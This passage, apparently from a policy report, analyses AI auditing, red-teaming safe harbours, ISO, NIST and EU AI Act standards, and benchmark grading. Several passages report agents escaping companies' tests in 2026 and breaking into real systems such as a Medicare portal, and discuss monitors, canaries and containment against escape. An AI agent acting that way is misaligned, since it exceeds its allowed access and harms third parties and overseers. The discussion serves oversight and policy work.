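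Embedded evaluators need the developer's consent, but journalists and academics often test products without it. This can break a company's terms of service, and the company may suspend their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith research. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

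In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety and bias research from the law against bypassing digital locks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, offers evaluators more protection. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' data alone. American researchers still depend largely on each company's own policy for protection.

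### State measures on auditors

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, whereas California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what developers publish and report. How much an annual audit adds depends on its criteria. An auditor who checks a company only against its own safety policy can find violations of that policy, but won't assess whether the policy is strong enough.

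As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have applied its own plan for controlling risk, approved by the attorney general, and reported every year to the attorney general and the legislature. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

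The more modest AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, required AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and gave the public a way to report misconduct. Auditors would deliver their reports to the audited company and could not take a job there for a year afterwards. These rules borrow sensibly from financial auditing, but they regulate auditors' conduct without defining what makes a system safe.

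### Whether audits are premature

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If the auditor has to rely on judgement, the public is trusting a different group of experts. An official certificate could make matters worse by giving that judgement more authority than it deserves.

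The reply is that a field learns which criteria work by auditing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) includes the claim that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. An evaluator can test part of this by planting examples and counting how many the monitors miss. After several such attempts, a standards body would have definite criteria to write down. Financial auditing developed in a similar order. In 1933, American law began to require audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public, but the accounting profession did not begin to issue a regular series of accounting principles until 1939.

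The comparison with financial auditing is limited because an accountant can verify a company's cash, but nobody can yet measure a model's intentions. Still, Cotra's objection mainly concerns audits that end in a simple pass. Settled criteria are necessary for protecting a company from lawsuits because it passed, but not for publishing what an outsider checked and what the developer withheld.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and elsewhere propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as the baseline for frontier AI now, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under this scale,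 a six-week visit with pre-approved staff could still earn a published result, but the level published with it would show that it provided less than the highest assurance.

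## How technical standards for AI are written

The settled criteria that an auditor needs usually come from a technical standard. The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, created in 2017. It is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020, according to ISO. In June 2026 ISO listed more than 40 published documents and almost 50 projects under way. Only four of these documents and projects belonged to the committee's series on testing AI, and only one of the four was finished.

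### From proposal to publication

A proposal for an ISO standard usually comes from a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's ISO member, a majority of member countries must approve the project before a working group drafts the text. The group's experts mostly come from companies, universities and public agencies, and under ISO's rules they give their own views. Each country has a mirror committee, a domestic group that studies the later drafts and decides how the country will comment and vote.

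A draft becomes an International Standard if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If all 31 countries participating in 2020 voted and nobody else did, 8 votes against would exceed a quarter and block the draft. A Technical Specification, a less settled document for subjects that are still developing, needs only the two-thirds majority, so blocking one would take 11 votes against. All four documents in the testing series are Technical Specifications.

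Even this easier route is slow. Work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems, appears to have begun in 2022, judging by the project number in BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2* (2025) dates the draft to 26 May 2025, and ISO (2025) published the final text that November.

A document on red teaming is further behind. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a record kept by Serbia's standards institute, shows that the committee registered the project on 15 April 2025. Fourteen months later it was still at the same official stage, although experts may have been drafting it. In about the same time, models went from failing UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges to succeeding on most attempts, so a standard that described particular attacks could be out of date before the vote. The committee has wisely chosen a scope that does not depend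 on any one technology, though such guidance will leave more to each tester's judgement.

ISO does not pay the experts who write its standards. If a specialist costs an employer $250,000 a year and spends one day a week on a standard for three years, the employer contributes $150,000 of staff time, plus travel costs. A large AI developer can easily afford that and can also place employees on the mirror committees of several countries, but few charities can do either.

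ISO gives some other organisations a formal link to SC 42, including Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. They can see the committee's documents and contribute, but cannot vote. The public cannot read the working documents without an account, and the finished overview of testing, which was 34 pages long in its last draft, costs 159 Swiss francs.

### Terms, management and tests

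The word "standard" covers documents that do very different jobs.

| What the standard covers | Example | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology | The writer uses words in the agreed sense |
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | The organisation has the required procedures and follows them |
| Test methods | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, on testing AI systems | Someone tested the system in a recognised way |
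| Performance | The injury limits in a car crash test | The product achieved the required result |

No title in SC 42's list suggests a performance limit for frontier models, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers. The committee has made the most progress on terminology and management, which are easier to agree on because nobody has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

Standardizing terms can take years. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, was published in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. As of June 2026, an amendment on generative AI had completed its main vote, but ISO had not yet published it.

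### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out requirements for an AI management system. This is not software but the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its work on AI. To be certified, an organisation has to:

- decide which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers;
- adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it;
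- assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society;
- choose measures to control those risks, and compare them with a list of 38 in the standard's annex;
- give a reason for including or excluding each measure on the list;
- keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

One of the 38 measures, on testing, requires the organisation to define and document how it will check its AI system, and to specify criteria for using those checks. The organisation chooses the criteria itself. One company could decide to release a chatbot only if it gives fewer than one harmful answer in 100,000 tests, and another could accept one in 100. Both could be certified if they documented their reasoning and followed their own rules. The certificate is therefore evidence about how the company is managed, but not direct evidence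 about how its model behaves.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Schellman, an American auditing firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), issued the certificate. An accreditation body checks whether a certifier has competent, impartial auditors. The certifier reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and examines records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. Certification doesn't require anyone to test the model. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. ISO/IEC 42006 sets additional requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including requirements for their auditors' knowledge of AI.

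About 18 months after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a faulty test set-up involving an outside company had let its models break into real systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers responsibilities shared with suppliers, so the case shows that certification doesn't prevent every management failure either. But nobody knows how many other failures the required procedures prevented. For a hospital choosing between two suppliers of AI software, a certificate is some evidence that the supplier keeps records and will respond to complaints, but a government worried about a frontier model's ability to attack computer networks needs different evidence.

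### The standards for test methods

The testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, should eventually come closer to what that government needs. Its published overview adapts the software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. Testers start from the risks of the system and its development, and choose techniques to suit them. This matches the International Network's advice to set an objective before choosing a benchmark.

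The next document covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) lists mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation among the document's methods. SGS sells testing and certification, so it profits from new standards. By June 2026, a second version of the verification and validation document had reached the approval stage, while the projects on red teaming and on the quality of text-generating systems had only been registered. None of the four documents focuses mainly on uplift trials or propensity tests, so the methods behind several important decisions of 2026 will probably lack an international standard for years.

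Other standards bodies work on narrower questions:

- IEEE, an engineers' association, published IEEE 7001 in 2021. It defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, separately for groups such as users and accident investigators. In its ballots, individual experts or companies usually vote rather than countries.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published Recommendation Y.3172 in 2019. It describes how to build machine learning into telephone and data networks.
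- ETSI, a European standards organisation that began in telecommunications, published TS 104 223 in 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for AI, from design to retirement, and builds on a British government code of practice.

An ETSI requirement to protect a model from theft is much easier to check than a claim that the model will not deceive its users, which partly explains why security standards are further ahead.

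### Guidance without votes

NIST can publish guidance without a vote by countries or companies. It usually releases a draft for public comment and then decides for itself what to change. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility and set policy), map (describe the system's purpose and whom it could affect), measure (test the system and track its risks) and manage (decide which risks to deal with first and act on them). A bank that uses a chatbot would put someone in charge and list the ways in which wrong advice could hurt customers. It would then measure how often the chatbot gives wrong advice, for which the framework sets no limit, and restrict or withdraw the service if necessary.

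In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks, including made-up answers and help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. Few organisations could carry out all of them, so each organisation must again choose which ones to take.

NIST's later documents on testing are more specific. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the agency's testing centre released in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and warns that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable answers better than tasks that involve people or change over time. The centre also took this work to the International Network, and NIST credits it with influencing the members' February 2026 consensus.

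A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with a problem that also affected The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that it distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. To estimate the second, NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models. A simple version is:

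log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − d

Here p is the chance that the model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability, and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. That makes the uncertainty about new questions explicit, but the estimate will be wrong if the benchmark's questions are not typical of that population.

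On 24 November 2026 the centre, by then called CAISSI, asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies now use for AI.) The draft addresses a subject missing from both the ISO series and the Network's guidance.

### Zero drafts

NIST also wants to speed up formal standards through its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, by doing much of the drafting before a committee starts. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it, then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. The body's members still debate the text and vote on it. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025), one reason for the project is that standards need input from people affected by AI as well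 as those who build it. People who cannot spend three years on a committee may still be able to email comments to NIST.

NIST started with two of the four topics it had offered. The first draft, on what developers should publish about their models and datasets, appeared in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments. NIST took about 16 months to publish this draft, and the formal process had not yet begun. The project has made it easier to take part but has not yet been shown to save time.

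For the other draft, on testing and evaluation, NIST plans a general framework based on clear concepts and each organisation's own objectives, rather than focusing on specific test methods. That should make agreement easier, but two laboratories following the framework could still get scores as different as those in the Llama pilot.

### Guidance in five months

NIST can move faster when it skips some of these steps. In May 2026 it held a workshop on managing AI incidents. That summer, agents escaped from several companies' tests. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

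The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach the operator's limits or undermine human oversight. The National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The document also defines a near-miss. Shared definitions are useful because companies that count different things as incidents cannot compare their records.

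The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Operators should restrict agents to an approved list of addresses and place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, they should preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved and check that the repaired controls work, for example by replaying the incident. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agents compromised. The Vanguard USA adds that senior leaders should accept the remaining risk before a training run or test starts or resumes.

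NIST took much longer over its previous guidance on responding to incidents, publishing the draft of *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2024) in April 2024 and the final version a year later. ExecutiveGov reports that Task Group 8, the part of a NIST consortium that works on monitoring and containing agents, gave feedback on the October practices. NIST apparently held no public comment period, so the organisations that develop and test agents had a better chance to influence the text than those that agents might attack.

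A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a related criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He points out that the document does not address the victims of the summer's incidents, because they were not training or testing agents. He also objects that its definition leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked, and that its advice on monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in wider guidance. His objection about tricked agents is weaker than it sounds, because existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attackers. But the lack of advice for victims is a real gap. By his account, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. The practices include notifying those affected, but they are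 voluntary, so victims cannot insist on it.

Publishing quickly was still reasonable while companies were running similar tests every week. NIST also plans slower work, including a revision of its main incident guidance, after a workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that this work has no deadlines, so the quick version risks becoming permanent. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Courts could then give weight to a text that most of the public had no chance to comment on.

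### A benchmark that works like a standard

A benchmark published by industry rather than government can gain similar influence. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released AILuminate in December 2024 to measure how often chatbots give harmful answers. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons publishes about 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test. A group of specially trained language models classifies each answer by whether it breaks the benchmark's rules.

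The grade depends on the share of violating answers. For every grade except the top one, that share is compared with a reference built from relatively safe open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times the reference rate |
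| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Suppose the reference gives violating answers to 1 per cent of prompts. A chatbot that does so 0.4 per cent of the time is graded Very Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference with a rate of 0.25 per cent, the same chatbot's rate is 1.6 times the reference rate and its grade falls to Fair, although its behaviour has not changed. Updating the reference encourages companies to keep improving, but buyers cannot compare grades from different editions.

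The limit for Excellent is fixed at fewer than 12 violating answers to the 12,000 secret prompts. At a rate just below 0.1 per cent, a chatbot that received a million similar requests would still give nearly 1,000 harmful answers, and how serious that is would depend on what they contain.

MLCommons' working group on AI risk chose these cut-offs. Its members came from companies, universities and civil society groups, and included employees of Google, whose models the benchmark grades. The group set the multiples of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 by judgement rather than from an estimate of harm. No national body voted on the cut-offs, but if a bank's contract requires a chatbot graded at least "Good", the cut-off binds the supplier just as an ISO standard would.

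The quality of the grade also depends on the models that score the answers. A different automatic grader performed poorly in the International Network's ten-language exercise, which gives MLCommons good reason to keep checking its own grader against human judgments in every language it covers.

### Who should decide what is acceptable

AILuminate's overall grade counts a defamatory answer as much as one that helps with a weapon. This weighting is a value judgment, though it looks like arithmetic. Critics of standards bodies object that unelected committees make many such judgments, about fairness, privacy or acceptable risk, mostly out of public view. The objection is more serious when a law relies on the result, as EU law does with harmonised standards.

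Defenders reply that the process is more open than it looks. Countries vote, so one company cannot impose its preferences on its own. Anyone can comment on drafts through a national body such as BSI, and consumer groups and unions have a formal link to the committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 adds that SC 42 runs free public workshops. Defenders also argue that writing a test method requires knowledge few members of the public have, and that a parliament would do it badly.

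Questions of method, such as how many tokens a model gets in a test or how to calculate a margin of error, are for specialists. The case for letting them also decide how much harm to accept is much weaker, because an AI engineer has no better claim to decide that than a nurse or a teacher. Being allowed to comment on a standard does not give someone a vote on it, and the people with the most time to comment usually work for the companies concerned.

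Giving the whole task to a government agency would not remove the problem. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. An elected government has more right than a committee to set such priorities, but if it can rewrite technical guidance at will, it may also weaken a measurement because it dislikes the result.

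It would be better for specialists to define the test and require testers to publish the rate of harmful answers for each hazard, and for a legislature, or a regulator answerable to it, to set the limit. MLCommons could publish those rates beside its grades. Then a regulator that considers weapons worse than defamation could set a stricter limit for weapons without building a new benchmark.

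## European standards that carry legal weight

Under EU law, legislators set requirements for AI systems, and specialists on a standards committee work out how to meet and test them. The legislators stated most of the requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate level" of accuracy, so the committee, or the company that sells the system, largely decides how many errors are acceptable.

In 2026 the committee finished EN 18286, its first standard for the AI Act. It sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a provider (the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name) uses to make sure its products comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, had published the standard by the end of July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that it became applicable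 on 14 October, after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. It is the first standard cited there under the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), and no other appears to have followed by early December.

A standard carries legal weight under the Act only if the Commission cites it. In November, China's market regulator announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality developed under Chinese leadership, according to *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Even if that is correct, following the standard gives a company no legal advantage without a citation from the Commission.

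### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act reserves its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds the quality management system. A standard on one of these subjects gains legal weight in five steps:

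1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements to cover. The request for the AI Act lists ten areas.
2. JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that the two organisations set up in 2021, drafts the text. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and advise, but they do not draft or vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, called the enquiry, and their national members normally then hold a formal vote.
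4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
5. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

This last effect is called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the product breaks the law. A provider can also follow only part of a standard and gain the presumption for that part.

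The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 covers only Article 17, so a company that follows it still has to show by other means that its product is accurate and that people can oversee it. If the European Parliament or a member state considers a cited standard inadequate, it can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

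In step 4, the Commission checks the standard against a list of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It described several of these criteria in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion suits standards for toys or lifts better than it suits EN 18286, because Article 17 regulates the company itself.

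### Complying without a standard

Standards are voluntary, and the Act's duties apply whether or not a standard exists. Without one, a provider has to work out what the Act requires, choose its own methods and document why they are adequate, and an authority may later disagree.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment whether or not it has applied cited standards. For biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, Article 43 allows this only if the provider has fully applied cited standards or the Commission's equivalent. Otherwise, the provider must go to an outside notified body. If a standard is missing, the provider may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment, as well as being less certain that its system complies.

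If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help a company decide what to do, but would not shift the burden of proof.

### From Article 15 to a test report

Article 15 requires a company that sells software for sorting job applications to ensure that the software achieves an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, the company must test the software against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the software's purpose. Neither article sets a required accuracy percentage.

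JTC 21 is dealing with accuracy and robustness, two of the ten areas in the Commission's request, in a separate "trustworthiness framework". For now, the company therefore has a cited standard only for how it organises its testing. Article 17 requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, describes how the draft turns Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can implement and audit. The published standard is not specific to any sector, and no single accuracy figure could sensibly apply to both recruitment software and medical devices.

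The table shows how the Act divides the decisions about testing.

| Decision | What the Act fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of accuracy | The company must define it before testing and state it in the instructions | Which measure to use |
| Pass mark | It must suit the intended purpose | The number |
| Timing of tests | At the latest before sale; the procedures must state how often | The frequency |
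| Number of test cases | No figure | The sample size |
| Test reports | Dated and signed; the company keeps the technical documentation for 10 years | What to record beyond the required contents |
| Automatic logs of the system's use | The company keeps those under its control for at least six months | Any longer period that suits the purpose |

The firm numbers in the table are for how long to keep records. The choice of measure matters. Suppose the company tests its software on 1,000 applications, of which 100 come from qualified people. Software that rejected everybody would be 90 per cent accurate but useless. A better measure is the share of qualified applicants the software accepts, and the company might set its pass mark at 95 per cent.

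If the software accepts 95 of the 100, it passes. But the 95 per cent Wilson interval for that result runs from 89 to 98 per cent, so the software's true rate may well be below the company's own pass mark. To test robustness, the company could reformat the same applications or add spelling mistakes and count how many decisions change. It would again have to decide how many changes are too many.

A good accuracy standard could remove some of this freedom. It could require companies to report wrongly rejected applicants separately, or to test enough cases for the lower end of the interval to clear the pass mark. The 95 per cent pass mark itself is harder to standardise, because it is a judgement about how many qualified people a machine may turn away. If the standard lets the company choose the number, the presumption of conformity could protect a company with a low pass mark, as long as it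 justified the number and kept good records. If JTC 21 sets the number, it will be making that judgement instead of the legislature.

### Why the standards were late

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, contains the standards committee's own timetable. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission issued a new request that matched the final Act and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were then due to begin.

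According to the presentation, the standards were delayed because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many interests takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. In February 2025, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

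The Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, for quality management because it found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by risk. Accepting it could have saved time, and the Commission says it prefers to build on international standards, which CEN can adopt in full. But the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

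The Commission was right to refuse to cite ISO/IEC 42001. Under that standard, a recruitment company could list a lawsuit, a lost customer and an unfairly rejected applicant as risks, and give most of its attention to the first two. It could also choose which of its AI systems the management system covers, whereas Article 17 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a high-risk system. If the Commission had cited the standard, authorities would have had to presume that companies following it complied with the Act, even though it was written for another purpose.

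In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. The working groups would see each draft for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, there would be no formal vote, and any comments would be considered for the next version of the standard.

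EN 18286 was already further along. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and the blogger adamleonsmith pointed out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it had overtaken a standard on logging. It seems to have gone to a vote despite the new shortcut, since CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that voting on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. That was about 14 months after the original deadline, and the Commission cited the standard four months later.

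### How the delay changed the law

By mid-2026, providers were weeks away from duties for which they had no cited standards. The EU postponed these duties through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the postponement is meant to allow time for the standards and other support.

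| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, education, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that EU product law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the duties would have begun once standards and other support were available, and on the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan around and prevent anyone from postponing the law by slowing down the committee, but the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are still missing.

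If the remaining standards were approved at the end of December 2026 and the Commission took four months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, providers of recruitment software would have about seven months to put them into practice. Lack of time was already one of the main complaints in an interview study of 23 organisations that Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel published in March 2025. The study also found that compliance costs are a heavier burden for small companies and that large ones have more influence over the drafting. Twenty-three organisations are too few to show how common these problems are, and companies facing new duties have an interest in asking for more time. But the committee's record since then supports their concern about the timetable.

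Postponement also has a permanent effect. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules apply to a system already in service on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly may stay outside these rules, whereas under the original timetable the software would have had to comply from its first day on sale. The 16 extra months help companies that want to comply but cannot yet tell how. The delay harms applicants whom faulty software rejects in the meantime, although they can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law.

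### Who sits on the committee

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. In 2025 she received one from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. The group argued that the Commission had allowed a committee dominated by large companies to develop standards with legal force in secret. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. On 26 September the Ombudswoman sent the Commission detailed questions and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

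The campaign group and the Commission gave very different accounts of the membership. The campaign group identified 143 participants, with more than half from companies or consultancies, 16 per cent from universities and 9 per cent (about 13 people) from civil society. These figures appear in questions that the European Commission (2025) had answered that January. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

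Both figures could be correct. A self-employed consultant might count as a consultancy in the first and as an independent in the second, and neither figure shows who the consultant's clients are. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the official membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission has no statistics of its own.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group on quality management and risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this participation, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but the money has to cover their work on standards for every kind of product.

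The Commission defended industry's role on the grounds that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons for companies to take part, but not for keeping the public from knowing which companies do.

The legal dispute depends on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about defective building stone in Ireland, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose rules keep working documents confidential.

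In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudswoman acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and makes it inclusive. But she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her requests are not legally binding.

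The Commission's legal argument is plausible, but under it the public has a right to see the text only after the important choices have been made. The Commission also points to the public enquiry, in which anyone may comment on a draft. That argument is weaker for the six accelerated drafts, because a comment that identifies a fault may not lead to a change until the next version. The Ombudswoman's request came six weeks after EN 18286 took legal effect, but it could still affect the standards on accuracy and risk management.

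### Speed and consensus

JTC 21 badly missed a deadline that was never realistic. A European standard takes about six years on average, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), and the first request allowed less than two. EN 18286 took about three years and two months from that request to publication. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would cut the average to four years, still twice as long as the AI Act's original timetable allowed. The proposal would also allow more use of alternative technical specifications and make some of the standards cited in EU law free to read. Parliament and the member states still have to consider it.

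Those who want to move faster can argue that an imperfect standard is better than none, because companies without one have to guess how to comply, and small companies are least able to afford lawyers. A few experienced people can also make ten overlapping documents consistent more easily than a large committee can. Those who prefer to wait for consensus can argue that the people who bear the risks, such as job applicants and patients, influence the text mainly through the slow stages that CEN and CENELEC shortened. The experts who were "already active" in 2025 probably also had employers that could afford to keep them involved.

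Letting a small group write the drafts seems a reasonable way to save time, since others can still correct its work. Postponing the comments is harder to justify, because a standard has full legal effect as soon as the Commission cites it, and companies will build their procedures around the first version. Before citing any of the six accelerated drafts, the Commission could limit the damage by publishing the unresolved comments and excluding from the citation any clause that they seriously dispute. Providers would then have a presumption of conformity for the rest of the standard and would have to justify their own approach on the disputed point.

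## Laws that require developers to test

Some governments imposed duties on AI developers before testing standards existed. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required the US Commerce Department to collect safety test results from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies also had to report how they protected their models from theft. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

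The order made companies report tests but did not make them run any particular one. Until NIST wrote guidance on red teaming, a company had to send whatever results it had on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, so a company that had tested less had less to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes oversight under his 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, as voluntary.

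### Why laws count computation

A legislature that wants to cover dangerous models has to say which ones it means before anyone has tested them. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is convenient because the developer can work it out before training starts. For a standard language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is approximately:

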